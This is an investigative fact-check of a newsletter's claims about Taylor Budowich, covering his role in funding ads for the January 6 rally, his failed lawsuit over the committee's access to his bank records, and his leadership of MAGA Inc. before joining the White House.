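Popular Information's label for Budowich, "January 6 operative", refers to roughly a week of paid work at the end of 2020. He helped get a wealthy donor's money to a nonprofit, which used it to promote the rally where Trump spoke just before his supporters attacked the Capitol. Most of the evidence comes from the House January 6 committee, whose staff questioned Budowich under oath on December 22, 2021, and gathered text messages among the people who funded and organized the rally.

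### From Tea Party Express to the Trump campaign

Early in his career, Budowich worked under the Republican strategist Sal Russo at Tea Party Express, a conservative California group founded in 2009. He later moved into Florida politics. In the 2020 election, he worked for Trump's campaign as chief of staff to Donald Trump Jr. and adviser to Kimberly Guilfoyle, a senior campaign official who was then Trump Jr.'s partner.

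Budowich testified that this job ended on November 15, 2020, twelve days after the election. Popular Information wrote that he "worked closely" with Trump Jr. and Guilfoyle after the defeat to overturn the result, but by his account he worked for them for less than two weeks of the two months between the election and the attack. He could have kept helping them after that, but the newsletter's only specific example is the rally advertising, and most of the known messages about it are between Budowich and Caroline Wren.

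Wren was a fundraiser who had worked with Budowich on the campaign, where Guilfoyle was her boss. Trump Jr. and Guilfoyle spoke at the rally, and the conservative youth organization Turning Point USA paid $60,000 for their speeches. Mother Jones reported during Trump's 2024 campaign that Turning Point had received money from the donor who paid for Budowich's advertising. This shared funding does not show that Budowich was working for his former bosses.

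### How the money appeared

Planning for the rally had begun before Budowich became involved. On December 19, Trump had called his supporters to Washington, promising a "wild" protest. In the January 6 committee's *Deposition of Justin Caporale* (2022), Caporale, who produced the event, described the confusion that followed. An organizer named Cindy Chafian asked him on December 23 for the price of an event on January 6. Shortly after Christmas, Kylie Kremer of Women for America First, the group that held the rally permit, asked him to manage the production. On the morning of December 26, Wren texted Caporale to ask who was organizing the rally, and he did not know.

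Wren asked because she had found someone willing to pay, Julie Fancelli, an heir to the Publix supermarket fortune. Fancelli was a fan of the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones and had heard about the protest on his show. Jones told listeners that Trump needed ten million people in Washington to "overturn the fraud". On December 21 or 22, Fancelli asked Wren how much it would cost to bring a large crowd, and Wren drafted budgets of between $30,000 and $500,000. Fancelli offered $3 million when they met at her home in Florida on December 26.

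Fancelli was a donor who had stopped giving to Trump but resumed after Wren approached her about a year before the rally. In early December, she also wrote a $100,000 check to Sidney Powell, a lawyer who promoted false theories about voting machines. Popular Information called Fancelli "a top Trump fundraiser", which confuses her role with Wren's.

Wren texted Budowich the news that day and asked him to guess the budget for "our bus project". Budowich replied "Lololol", and later wrote, "Rich people are so odd." The word "our" suggests that they had already discussed bringing supporters to Washington by bus, so he may have become involved slightly before the first known message.

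Budowich then texted Katrina Pierson, another former Trump campaign adviser, that he had "big money for the rally on the 6th". Caporale believed Budowich also contacted him around this time to ask who was involved in producing the event, but could not recall the exact conversations.

### Why the Tea Party connection mattered

Budowich took on the job of persuading people to attend the January 6 rally. The January 6 committee (2021) wrote in its subpoena letter that he had asked a 501(c)(4) nonprofit to run radio and social media advertisements for the rally. The committee did not name the nonprofit, but Mother Jones reported that Budowich helped steer $200,000 of Fancelli's money to Tea Party Express. The amount and his role match, so the two accounts almost certainly describe the same transaction.

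Tea Party Express, Budowich's former employer, was a practical choice. Fancelli made her offer eleven days before the rally, which left little time to find an organization that could accept a large donation and start buying advertisements. Budowich already knew the people there, and the group's years of organizing conservative activists made it a natural sponsor for a pro-Trump rally.

A nonprofit also offered donors privacy. Because the advertisements promoted a rally after the presidential vote, they would not normally have counted as independent expenditures, and no FEC report would have named Fancelli. Popular Information was right to call the nonprofit dark money in this sense, although none of the known messages shows that Budowich chose it for secrecy.

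In a more serious allegation, the committee wrote in its letter that it had reason to believe nobody had told the nonprofit itself where the money came from. If so, Budowich's former colleagues agreed to promote the rally without knowing who was paying. Mother Jones later identified Fancelli as the source but did not report whether Tea Party Express knew that at the time.

### The path of the money

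The payments can be followed from Fancelli to the companies that did the work:

1. On December 26, 2020, Fancelli told Wren that she would give $3 million, and Wren texted Budowich about it.
2. On December 28, Wren sent Fancelli a detailed budget that divided the money among several organizations.
3. Budowich helped direct part of the money to Tea Party Express.
4. On December 29, Fancelli's assistant wired out $2.3 million, including $200,000 for Tea Party Express.
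5. Tea Party Express agreed to pay $109,000 to a company called Go Big Media for a website promoting the rally, a deal that Budowich helped arrange.
6. Budowich's own company earned a $15,000 commission in connection with the donation, and Go Big Media owed him another $3,750 for the website deal.

Fancelli sent more in the following days, bringing her total to about $2.7 million. Tea Party Express received about 7 percent of that. Mother Jones gave these amounts for the main recipients of the first round of payments:

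| Recipient | Amount | Connection to the rally |
|---|---|---|
| Turning Point USA | $1,000,000 | Rented buses and paid a speaking fee, among other expenses |
| Save the US Senate | $400,000 | None; it worked on the Senate runoff elections in Georgia |
| Women for America First | $300,000 | Held the permit and helped pay for the event |
| Tea Party Express | $200,000 | Promoted the rally |
| Rule of Law Defense Fund | $150,000 | Paid for a promotional video, other publicity and a donor dinner |

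Several groups worked to build the crowd, and Budowich's project was not the largest. Turning Point told Fancelli it had spent $265,000 mobilizing Trump supporters, which allowed it to rent dozens of buses that brought thousands of people to Washington. No comparable figure is known for the Tea Party Express campaign, and radio and online advertisements are harder to link to attendance than bus rides are. Many people the advertisements reached would already have heard Trump's own appeal.

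Budowich earned $18,750 in commissions, while Wren earned almost $200,000 from donations she had sought from Fancelli in the weeks before the rally. Wren told the committee that she did not recall whether she knew about Budowich's $15,000, but that she would not have objected. A source told Mother Jones that Fancelli was generally aware of Wren's commissions. Nobody has reported whether Fancelli knew about Budowich's, and she declined to answer the committee's questions.

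### Was it more than $200,000?

The committee put the sum at "approximately $200,000" in its subpoena letter. Mother Jones, which had access to later committee material, reported the sum as $200,000. Popular Information wrote "over $200,000" without explaining the extra amount. The difference is probably small, and "about $200,000" is the better-supported figure.

The newsletter may have made a larger error in describing what the money bought. It reported that the whole sum went toward radio and social media advertisements, but Tea Party Express also agreed to pay $109,000 for a website. If that payment and Budowich's $15,000 commission both came out of Fancelli's donation, $76,000 was left for advertisements and everything else. Tea Party Express may have used other money for the website, or Go Big Media's fee may have also covered some advertising. The safest description is that Budowich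 directed about $200,000 toward promoting the rally, including advertising.

### What Budowich told the committee

The committee's chairman, Bennie Thompson, signed the subpoena letter on November 22, 2021. He gave Budowich until December 6 to hand over documents and scheduled his testimony for December 16. Budowich testified on December 22 and later sued over the committee's access to his bank records.

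The committee released the transcript a year later, on December 29, 2022, according to Daily Kos' *Jan 6 committee releases 19 witness transcripts* (2022). The same release included Donald Trump Jr.'s interview. Just Security's list of the transcripts dates Budowich's deposition to December 22, 2022, a year after it took place. Both outlets identify him as a spokesman for Trump, but he took that job after the attack.

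Caporale's transcript, hosted by the Government Publishing Office, shows how committee depositions worked. Staff had witnesses sworn in, warned them that deliberately giving Congress false information was a crime, and told them they could refuse a question only by claiming a privilege the committee recognized. These rules make Budowich's testimony more valuable than a press statement, although he still had an interest in making his role sound small.

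Budowich was also more forthcoming than several others in the same chain of payments. Fancelli refused to discuss the subject, citing her constitutional rights. Charlie Kirk, who ran Turning Point, invoked his Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination, and Kremer did the same when asked about fundraising. Budowich described his work on the rally but declined to say whether he believed Trump's claims of election fraud.

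Budowich said Wren brought him into a limited project, which he worked on from California and Nevada. He stopped on January 2 and did not attend the rally. He testified that he had not spoken directly with Trump about this work.

These details are plausible and consistent with the known messages. They help distinguish Budowich from the people who ran the event in Washington, such as Caporale, but they matter less for judging the advertising, which he could arrange from anywhere. His statement about Trump does not rule out that Trump learned of the work from someone else, though no known message shows that he did.

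At 12:34 p.m. on January 6, while Trump was speaking at the rally, Budowich emailed Go Big Media to make sure it would send his check to the right address, according to a person familiar with the communications who spoke to Mother Jones. The email about his unpaid commission does not contradict his testimony that he had stopped working on January 2, but it does show that he still had a financial interest in the promotion.

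His explanation of the rally's purpose is harder to accept. Budowich told the committee that he saw his work as a way of "celebrating the president's accomplishments". But the organizers had scheduled the rally for the day Congress met to certify Joe Biden's victory, and Fancelli was paying for a crowd after hearing Jones say that Trump needed one to overturn the result. Budowich may not have shared her reasons or known all of them. Still, as an experienced political operative, he could hardly have missed the significance of the date, and he connected the rally to the Capitol in a text to Wren.

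### The text about marching on the Capitol

On December 31, 2020, Budowich texted Wren a suggestion for how Trump should end his speech: "Now go march on the capital [sic]. march to save America." Investigators asked him about the message at his deposition. Popular Information, which reported both the text and the questioning, did not include his answer.

Two days earlier, Caporale had texted Wren that there might be a call for the crowd to march to the Capitol "and make noise". The January 6 committee's *Final Report* (2022) cites that message, and Good Morning America quoted the passage. According to Mother Jones, the committee described the text as the earliest sign it had found that Trump planned to send his supporters to the Capitol. Wren therefore knew of a possible march before Budowich wrote to her. She may have told him about it, or he may have thought of it independently.

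The end of his suggestion also resembled the event's publicity. In the subpoena letter, the committee quoted a website with "march to save America" in its address, which told people they would march to the Capitol at 1 p.m. to protest the certification. Budowich may simply have been proposing that Trump finish with the rally's slogan. The committee did not say who built the site, so it is unclear whether it was the one Go Big Media produced. If it was, the promotion Budowich arranged told people to go to the Capitol as well as inviting them to hear a speech.

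Trump told the crowd to march to the Capitol, but no public evidence shows that Budowich's text influenced him. The text went to Wren, who was not one of Trump's speechwriters. Caporale, the rally's producer, testified that he had texted a White House aide, Robert Gabriel, about the logistics of the speech. *The Big Rip-Off*, an appendix to the January 6 committee's final report, identifies Ross Worthington as the speech's author and Gabriel as one of the people involved in writing it. The rally's producer was therefore linked to the speechwriters, but Budowich was not part of that link.

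The text does not mention violence or entering the building, and people commonly use "march on" for peaceful protests, including the 1963 March on Washington. The message still weakens Budowich's description of the rally as a celebration. He wanted Trump to send a crowd of supporters, many of whom believed the election had been stolen, to the place where Congress was about to confirm the result. Even a peaceful march could pressure lawmakers to reject the result.

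The Interior Department's inspector general later concluded, Mother Jones reported, that Women for America First lied when it told park officials it knew of no planned march. The group was privately preparing for one. The deception concerned the group's permit, and no known evidence shows that Budowich took part in it or knew about it. However, his text shows that at least one person outside the group was also discussing a march before the rally.

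### Was he a "key operative"?

Popular Information described Budowich as "a key operative" in the attempt to undermine the 2020 result. Besides the rally, Trump and his allies filed lawsuits, almost all of which they lost, put forward false slates of electors, and pressed Vice President Mike Pence to interfere with the count. Public evidence connects Budowich only to the rally's funding and promotion.

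The best argument for the newsletter's phrase is that Budowich was involved when the money first arrived. Mother Jones wrote that his messages with Wren and Pierson set millions of dollars in motion and helped the White House take over an event that activists had started. Without someone to connect Fancelli's money with people who could use it, the rally might have been smaller and less professional. A crowd near the Capitol also mattered to the wider effort to stop Biden from taking office, since the lawsuits had failed and the certification was one of the last chances left.

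But Wren did most of what made that takeover possible. She found Fancelli, wrote the budget and used her control of the money to push aside Amy Kremer, Kylie's mother and fellow organizer. Kremer complained to the committee that Wren got her way "because she's the money girl". Budowich learned of the donation from Wren and helped direct a small share of it. The rally already had a sponsor and a call from Trump before Budowich's first known message about it, so it would very probably have happened without him.

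The committee's appendix examines how the Trump campaign and the Republican Party raised more than $250 million after the election by telling supporters that it was stolen. Much of the money came from small donors, whom the campaign and the party misled about how they would spend it. The main text of the appendix discusses neither Budowich nor Fancelli, partly because her donations were separate from that fundraising. She gave to outside groups and largely followed a budget that Wren had sent her. Budowich was still working for the campaign when the fundraising began, but the committee does not describe him as having written, approved or directed the appeals.

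Budowich can fairly be called an "operative", since he was a political professional who earned commissions from the work. Calling him "key" to the effort as a whole is much harder to justify. The evidence supports the narrower claim that he helped fund and promote the rally and privately suggested that Trump send the crowd to the Capitol. It does not show that he planned or encouraged the attack, or that he worked on the lawsuits or the false electors.

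No prosecutor is known to have charged Budowich over any of this. By the time Mother Jones published its account, about 1,300 people, including Trump, faced charges related to January 6. The magazine described the fundraising and organizing by Budowich and the other operatives as legal, and reported no evidence that they had planned, advocated or joined the attack. It criticized them for making money by helping to assemble and mislead the crowd that carried out the attack.

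## The lawsuit over his bank records

Two days after Budowich testified about the rally advertising, he sued the committee that had questioned him. He tried to block access to his bank records and lost. Popular Information wrote that he wanted "to keep his bank records secret and protect the source of the cash", and identified that source as Julie Fancelli, but the dates do not fit the claim that he was protecting her.

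### A month's wait and a day's notice

On November 22, 2021, the committee ordered Budowich to produce records of his rally-related transactions from December 19, 2020, to January 31, 2021. The next day it subpoenaed his bank, JPMorgan Chase, for his records and those of his company, Conservative Strategies, going back to October 2020. The committee later said that this subpoena covered records up to the day it was issued, a period of more than a year.

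Budowich complied with the order addressed to him. His *Amended Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* lists 391 documents that his lawyers produced on December 14 and another 49, running to 1,700 pages, on December 17. The documents included records of the rally transactions. He testified for four hours on December 22.

JPMorgan originally had until December 7 to comply, but the committee moved the deadline to December 24, as the bank had requested. The bank did not tell Budowich about the subpoena until December 21, when it sent a letter to an address in Sacramento. He was in Washington for his deposition and said he received the letter at 7 p.m. Eastern time on December 23. The bank gave him until 5 p.m. the next day, Christmas Eve, to produce a legal document requiring it to stop complying. By his account, the federal court in Washington had already closed for the holiday weekend.

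The subpoena cannot have been a complete surprise to Budowich, because his lawyer had written to JPMorgan on December 16 as a precaution, objecting to any release of his records to Congress without a warrant. The letter didn't reach the bank until December 22, after the bank had sent its own letter. On December 24 his lawyers asked the bank and the committee to wait until January 3, and both refused. The House's chief lawyer, Douglas Letter, later explained that the House had already extended the deadline once and that the investigation was moving quickly, according to Roll Call's *Judge rejects effort to stop Jan. 6 panel from using bank records*.

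JPMorgan handed over the records on December 24. Budowich sued the same day, naming the bank, the committee, its members and House Speaker Nancy Pelosi. In *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*, Budowich (2021) asked the court to declare the subpoena invalid and prohibit its enforcement. His lawyers had seen only the subpoena's cover page. House lawyers later wrote that the bank had complied before he filed, but he learned of the handover only at a hearing on December 29, The Washington Times (2021) reported. Judge James Boasberg denied his request for an emergency order as moot because the bank had already handed over the records.

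### Why the judge could not order the records returned

On January 4, 2022, Budowich asked Boasberg to make the committee return the records, lock them away or destroy them. The Speech or Debate Clause of the US Constitution was an obstacle to this request. Under the clause, members of Congress "shall not be questioned in any other Place" for what they say in either chamber, which protects them from intimidation by presidents and hostile courts.

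The Supreme Court has long applied the Speech or Debate Clause to all "legislative acts", not just speeches. In *Eastland v. U.S. Servicemen's Fund* (1975), the Court held that these include authorized investigations and the subpoenas issued as part of them, because Congress needs information to write laws. It also told judges to check only briefly whether the investigation concerns something Congress could legislate on and whether the target reasonably falls within it. If both are true, the lawsuit against Congress ends.

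Budowich's request also faced the problem that the committee already had the documents. In 2017, the federal appeals court in Washington had ruled that judges may not order a congressional committee to return, destroy, or refrain from publishing subpoenaed documents. Such an order would let a court control what Congress does with information it has obtained. In 1995, the same court had declined a similar request even though the documents had essentially been stolen before they reached Congress.

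Boasberg refused Budowich's request at a hearing on January 20. "There is no case I've found, I don't think there can be one", he said, that would force Congress to return documents, however it had received them. He added that the clause would have barred the suit against the committee even if Budowich had filed before the handover. Budowich did not get a timely hearing because of the short notice, but he probably would have lost against Congress anyway.

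### His case against the committee

In February, Budowich filed a longer complaint arguing that the committee was improperly formed and so had no power to issue subpoenas. The House resolution that created it directed the Speaker to appoint 13 members, five of them after consulting the Republican leader. Pelosi appointed only nine, seven Democrats and two Republicans. According to the House January 6 Select Committee's *Motion for Summary Affirmance* (2022), however, Pelosi was willing to accept three of the five Republicans recommended by their leader, Kevin McCarthy, but he withdrew all five when she rejected the other two.

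Budowich also argued that the committee had no valid legislative purpose. He quoted members who spoke of referring crimes to prosecutors and holding people accountable, which he took as proof that they were doing law enforcement work and exposing political opponents. He added that the subpoena was too broad and violated his rights to privacy, free association and due process.

Boasberg dismissed the whole case on June 23, 2022. He did not need to decide whether Pelosi had followed the resolution, because a legislative act remains protected even when someone alleges that it broke House rules or the Constitution. The appeals court had already ruled against Trump on the committee's purpose in a separate case. Budowich's lawyers had also conceded that the committee had "some legislative purpose" and that some of the records he had produced could be relevant to its work.

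Budowich's complaint about the committee's membership was the more serious of the two, since the resolution did specify 13 members. The court did not rule on that complaint, so his loss does not show that the committee followed its own rules.

### The claims against the bank

Boasberg considered the nine claims against JPMorgan separately and rejected them all.

| Claim against JPMorgan | Why it failed |
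|---|---|
| The committee lacked authority and a valid purpose, and the handover violated the First, Fourth and Fifth Amendments | The bank had already complied, and Budowich sought no damages from it on these points. The constitutional claims also failed because a private bank does not become part of the government by obeying a subpoena |
| Right to Financial Privacy Act | The act does not apply to requests from Congress |
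| Privacy under the California constitution | Obeying a subpoena is not an "egregious breach of the social norms" |
| Unlawful business practice under California law | The privacy laws he cited allow banks to comply with subpoenas |
| Unfair business practice under California law | The bank had not acted immorally or oppressively, or against a specific public policy |

Budowich's complaint about notice relied mainly on the Right to Financial Privacy Act, a 1978 law that restricts how banks share customers' records with a "Government authority" and sets procedures the authority must follow. He argued that those procedures entitled him to formal notice and enough time to object. But the act defines a government authority as an "agency or department of the United States", and the two sides disagreed about whether that included Congress.

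Budowich pointed out that courts had sometimes called the branches of government "departments", as the Supreme Court did in 1803 when it wrote of the "judicial department" in *Marbury v. Madison*. Boasberg replied that the word ordinarily means a part of the executive branch, such as the Department of Labor. Congress had also dropped a provision from a draft of the act that would have covered its own access to bank records. In 2019, in a case about subpoenas for Trump's bank records, a federal appeals court in New York had likewise concluded that the act did not cover Congress. The act therefore did not entitle Budowich to any warning.

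Budowich also accused JPMorgan and its lawyer, Loretta Lynch, an attorney general under Barack Obama, of colluding with the committee to keep him out of court. Boasberg saw no indication that the bank had meant to harm him, and noted that defying a congressional subpoena can be a crime. He wrote that it was unclear what harm Budowich had suffered beyond "a compressed timeframe".

Still, Budowich had reason to be annoyed with his bank. It had the subpoena for four weeks before writing to him, and it had itself asked for the Christmas Eve deadline. An earlier letter would have given him time to take the matter to a judge, though he would probably have lost.

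### How the appeal ended

Budowich appealed in August 2022. In October, the House and JPMorgan asked the appeals court to uphold Boasberg's ruling without full written arguments or a hearing. A three-judge panel denied both requests on January 23, 2023, according to *Budowich v. Pelosi*, a history of the case by the Levin Center, which studies congressional oversight. The denial let the appeal continue but did not mean the judges agreed with Budowich.

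The two sides then agreed to drop the appeal, and the D.C. Circuit dismissed it in a short order dated March 8, *Budowich v. Pelosi* (2023). The judges did not rule on Budowich's arguments, and the order gives no reason for the agreement. Republicans had taken control of the House in January and the committee no longer existed, so both sides may have had little left to gain. Boasberg's dismissal remained in force, so Popular Information was right that Budowich lost.

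### Was he protecting Fancelli?

Fancelli was publicly known as a donor to the rally long before the lawsuit. On January 30, 2021, Bay News 9 (2021), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that she had committed about $300,000 to the rally, most of its cost. Axios' *Publix heiress' insurrection troubles* (2021) repeated the Journal's finding on November 22, the day the committee subpoenaed Budowich. But that money went to Women for America First, so these reports did not identify her as the source of the advertising money.

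The watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW) made that connection in December. Its *Publix heiress gave to third January 6th group* reported that Fancelli had given $200,000 to the State Tea Party Express, the nonprofit that promoted the rally. It also mentioned the committee's subpoena to Budowich, so readers could link him to the gift. The blog Joe.My.God. (2021) reproduced CREW's announcement, dated December 8. The next day, Salon's *Reclusive Publix heiress became obsessed with Alex Jones* (2021) summarized a Washington Post report that put her gifts to three rally groups at $650,000.

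| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 30, 2021 | The Wall Street Journal names Fancelli as a rally funder |
| November 23 | The committee subpoenas JPMorgan |
| December 8 | CREW names her as the source of the $200,000 |
| December 14 and 17 | Budowich gives the committee his documents |
| December 22 | Budowich testifies |
| December 24 | JPMorgan hands over the bank records, and Budowich sues |
| January 20, 2022 | Boasberg refuses to order the records returned |

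CREW had found Fancelli's name in the nonprofit's latest tax return, which the treasurer sent at CREW's request with the donors' names visible. The return wrongly described the group as a type of political organization that must disclose its donors, rather than as a 501(c)(4), and the treasurer later sent a corrected version. That same autumn, the group's chief strategist, Sal Russo, told ProPublica that he did not know who had given the money.

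The group's next return showed that most of the gift went to rally advertising. CREW's *Publix heiress-backed Jan. 6 group spent $180K on rally* found that the return listed $179,879 for producing and running the ads. The public could therefore trace the money from Fancelli to the ads without Budowich's bank records.

Those records might not have identified Fancelli anyway. Her assistant had wired the $200,000 to the nonprofit, so Budowich's bank statements would more likely show his company's commission than the original gift. By the time he sued, he had already given the committee records of his rally transactions and answered questions about the payments.

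Popular Information's sentence therefore puts events in a misleading order. Budowich wanted to keep his bank records from the committee, but the lawsuit could not have kept Fancelli's gift secret, because CREW had reported the gift 16 days before he sued. He might still have wanted to hide something else, since the bank's records covered a much longer period than the documents he had given the committee. No public evidence shows that the bank's records contained an undisclosed payment for the rally.

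After the January hearing, Budowich said that the case was "not merely about me or my personal bank records", which he joked would show little besides impulse purchases on Instagram. In the same statement, quoted in The Hill's *Judge denies Trump spokesman’s effort to force Jan. 6 committee to return*, he asked whether anything could stop "a partisan Congress" from invading citizens' privacy, and he predicted that Republicans would look to the ruling after winning the midterms. In a more combative statement on the day he sued, published in The National Pulse's *Far-Left Jan 6 Commission Demands Bank Records of Trump Staff*, he had said, "I will not allow some politicians to intimidate me for my support" of Trump.

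Budowich's explanation that the case was a matter of principle fits his conduct better than Popular Information's explanation does, since he kept the case going for more than a year after both Fancelli's gift and his bank records were out of his control. He did have reasons to present it that way. He was Trump's spokesman at the time, a public fight with the committee served his employer, and he was seeking damages.

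In his First Amendment claim, the part of the lawsuit closest to donor secrecy, Budowich argued that taking his financial records violated his freedom of association and would discourage political speech. The claim concerned his own accounts and did not mention donors, but defenders of anonymous giving make much the same argument, and it is consistent with his later refusal to name the AI group's donors.

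Budowich gave the committee financial information when it ordered him to, and sued when it obtained more from his bank. But the law generally allows the AI group to keep its donors private, and no congressional committee is known to have subpoenaed its donor list. His response to the 2021 investigation is weak evidence of what he would do if one did.

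## Running MAGA Inc. and working in the White House

By March 2026 Budowich had spent almost two years running MAGA Inc. and about eight months as a senior White House official. At MAGA Inc. he had raised and spent very large sums to support Trump from outside the campaign, and Innovation Council Action said it would do something similar. The White House job gave him recent working relationships with the administration whose policies the group wanted to promote.

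### Whether he founded MAGA Inc.

MAGA Inc. registered with the FEC on September 23, 2022, before that year's midterms and almost two months before Trump announced that he would run again. Popular Information gave a later date, writing that Budowich founded it during the 2024 election. Trump's allies announced the new super PAC with his support and named Budowich its executive director. By May 2024 he was its chief executive, according to InfluenceWatch, an online guide to political organizations.

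Budowich is more accurately described as MAGA Inc.'s first executive director than as its founder, because most of the early money came from Trump's side. Budowich was then Trump's spokesman, working through Save America, Trump's own political committee, which transferred $60 million to MAGA Inc. in 2022. "Founder" is not unreasonable, since the first director of a new committee usually does much of the work of setting it up, and ABC News used the word in a 2023 headline.

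Fox News also called Budowich the founder of the AI group. His being called the founder of MAGA Inc. had given little indication of who came up with the idea or who funded it.

### What MAGA Inc. raised and spent

ProPublica's *Make America Great Again Inc. MID-YEAR Filings* and *Make America Great Again Inc. MAY MONTHLY Filings* list the totals that the committee reported to the FEC for the first half of 2023 and for April 2024. Fox News' *Trump-aligned super PAC sees surge in fundraising* (2024) gives committee officials' figures for fundraising and cash for the second half of 2023. Spending in that period can be calculated from the other numbers.

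| Period | Raised | Spent | Cash at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| September to December 2022 | At least $60 million | At least $10 million | $54 million |
| January to June 2023 | $14.6 million | $38.0 million | $30.8 million |
| July to December 2023 | More than $46 million | About $54 million | More than $23 million |
| April 2024 | $12.8 million | $11.6 million | $34.5 million |

The table leaves out the two largest known gifts. Timothy Mellon, a banking heir, gave $50 million at the end of May 2024 and another $50 million in July, when his check made up more than 90 percent of what the committee raised that month. With these gifts included, MAGA Inc. raised at least $233 million while Budowich ran it. The true total is higher because this sum omits most donations from several months of 2024.

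In the first half of 2023, MAGA Inc. returned more than $12 million to Save America, another Trump committee, which had been covering his legal fees and asked for some of its money back. The refund was about a third of the money that left MAGA Inc.'s account in that period. MAGA Inc. had to keep its advertising independent of Trump's campaign, but its budget could still change when Save America needed cash.

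These figures make the AI group's $100 million pledge look ambitious but not absurd. In 2023, MAGA Inc. raised about $61 million and spent about $92 million, including the refund. Trump was seeking the Republican nomination that year, and the group had a large balance left over from 2022. Innovation Council Action pledged to spend more than MAGA Inc. did in 2023, in a year when Trump was not on the ballot. But Mellon alone gave MAGA Inc. $100 million in about two months. A group like this can reach its target very quickly if one or two donors give that much, and may struggle otherwise.

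It is less clear how many AI donors Budowich already knew. Popular Information reported that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded Andreessen Horowitz, both gave millions to a pro-Trump super PAC in 2024, but it did not name the group. Andreessen gave MAGA Inc. $3 million in the first half of 2025, and OpenAI's president and his wife made their $25 million gift that September, months after Budowich had left the committee. His record shows that he could work with very rich donors, but the best-known AI money reached MAGA Inc. after he left.

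### Where it advertised

MAGA Inc. did little in the 2022 midterms, the only midterms before 2026 in which Budowich ran a super PAC. It spent about $3.4 million each against the Democratic Senate candidates Raphael Warnock in Georgia and John Fetterman in Pennsylvania, and $3 million against Mark Kelly in Arizona. It spent less than $1 million in total supporting the Republicans Blake Masters in Arizona, Mehmet Oz in Pennsylvania and Adam Laxalt in Nevada. Democrats won the Senate races in all four states.

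That is a poor result, but a weak test of Budowich's ability. The committee had less than seven weeks before the election, and a few million dollars rarely decides a hard-fought Senate race. The $54 million it still held at the end of the year is more informative, because it shows the committee saved most of its money for the next election, when Trump himself would be running.

By the end of June 2023, MAGA Inc. had spent more than $23 million, almost entirely on advertisements attacking Ron DeSantis, the Florida governor and Trump's leading rival for the Republican nomination. It also filed an ethics complaint in Florida that accused DeSantis of running a shadow campaign for president. Budowich had worked on DeSantis's 2018 campaign for governor and then briefly as his deputy policy director for education.

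This history made somewhat more credible Budowich's warning in March 2026 that the AI group would "hold accountable" policymakers who did not stand with Trump. Republicans who favored state AI laws could not assume that Budowich would spare members of his own party or people he had once worked for. Still, a pro-Trump group has a more obvious reason to attack one of Trump's rivals for the presidential nomination than to attack a Republican legislator over AI policy, particularly when the party is trying to hold a narrow House majority.

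For the general election, Budowich concentrated on advertising in Pennsylvania, Georgia, Nevada and Arizona. In a 2024 memo, he treated Pennsylvania as critical and described plans to draw Black and Hispanic voters away from the Democrats. A presidential super PAC can concentrate on a few states, but the AI group would need a different plan because, to change how Congress votes on AI, it would have to choose among dozens of House and Senate races, many of them primaries with small electorates.

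### The rule against coordination

A super PAC can spend without limit only because it acts independently of the candidate it supports. The FEC uses a three-part test to decide whether an advertisement breaks that rule:

1. Someone other than the campaign paid for it.
2. Its content concerns the election, for example because it calls for a vote or names a candidate shortly before polling day.
3. The campaign was involved, for example by asking for the advertisement, helping to choose its audience or timing, or discussing its own plans in enough detail to shape it.

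An advertisement that meets all three parts counts as a contribution to the campaign, which a super PAC may not make. If Trump's campaign had privately told Budowich that it could not afford television time in Pittsburgh, and he had bought time there in response, MAGA Inc. would have broken the law, but generally not if he had learned the same fact from a newspaper. A campaign can also read a news story about a super PAC's memo on Pennsylvania and plan around it without any private conversation.

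Budowich stopped being Trump's spokesman once Trump declared his candidacy in November 2022. The law restricts cooperation between a super PAC and a candidate on election spending but does not forbid every conversation, although some accounts describe Budowich as legally barred from interacting with Trump at all. In practice, a super PAC's director has good reason to keep his distance, because an innocent conversation can later look like an illegal one.

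The restriction did not prevent Budowich from leaving MAGA Inc. to join Trump's campaign in August 2024. InfluenceWatch names David Lee and Chris Grant as the super PAC's top strategists after his departure.

The rule against coordinating with campaigns applied differently at Innovation Council Action because Trump was not a candidate in 2026. Budowich could discuss a national AI law with people around Trump without coordinating with a Trump campaign. Any advertisement supporting a congressional candidate still had to be independent of that candidate and the party.

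### The nonprofit beside the super PAC

While he led MAGA Inc., Budowich also ran Securing American Greatness, a pro-Trump nonprofit. Popular Information says he founded it and describes it as the super PAC's associated dark-money group. Political operatives often pair the two kinds of organization because a super PAC can campaign freely and a nonprofit can keep its donors private.

MAGA Inc. filed a 327-page report with the FEC for the second half of 2023 (Make America Great Again Inc., 2024). Such reports itemize contributions and payments, which is how the public learned about Mellon's gifts. As a nonprofit, Securing American Greatness did not have to publish a comparable list of donors.

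The AI operation was set up similarly, with Innovation Council PAC as the disclosed route for money and Innovation Council Action, a nonprofit, as the private one. MAGA Inc. was the main public vehicle for Trump's outside supporters and had disclosed hundreds of millions of dollars in contributions. Innovation Council PAC, by contrast, still had no money at the end of April 2026, and the nonprofit was the AI operation's public face.

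Popular Information wrote that Budowich had experience using "complex organizational structures" to keep donors anonymous. Securing American Greatness supports that claim, but the newsletter gave no figures for the nonprofit, so it did not show how much of his fundraising was anonymous. By contrast, MAGA Inc., which he ran, had to disclose its donors, and most of what is known about his fundraising comes from those disclosures.

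The two operations also shared a treasurer, Charles Gantt, who signed MAGA Inc.'s FEC reports while Budowich ran it and later became an officer of the AI nonprofit. A committee's treasurer is legally responsible for its reports but does not necessarily have any say over strategy. MAGA Inc. gave its address as care of Bulldog Compliance, in Beverly, Massachusetts, and still used that address in its report for May 2024. Gantt was also treasurer of a smaller committee that spent about $1.7 million in the 2024 election cycle, nearly all of it after Budowich had left MAGA Inc., according to ProPublica's *Make America Great Again Action Inc*.

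Gantt's presence at the AI group is good evidence that it used the same professional network as Trump's main super PAC. It is weaker evidence that MAGA Inc. controlled or funded the group, because campaign finance reporting specialists commonly work for several committees at once. It also doesn't show that Budowich recruited him. Gantt stayed at MAGA Inc. after Budowich left, so someone else in Trump's circle could have brought him in.

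### In the White House

Trump announced on November 13, 2024, that Budowich would join the White House as an assistant to the president and deputy chief of staff for communications and personnel. Budowich also became cabinet secretary, the official who coordinates between the White House and department heads. Susie Wiles, the incoming chief of staff, tentatively planned for him to also oversee the office that selects political appointees. He started on January 20, 2025.

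These broad jobs would have brought him into contact with officials across the government. Former MAGA Inc. spokeswoman Karoline Leavitt was White House press secretary, and Steven Cheung, the super PAC's former communications director, held the same title in the White House. When Budowich left the White House, they took over part of his work. Few people could have been better connected for an outside group that wanted to promote the president's policies in step with his own message.

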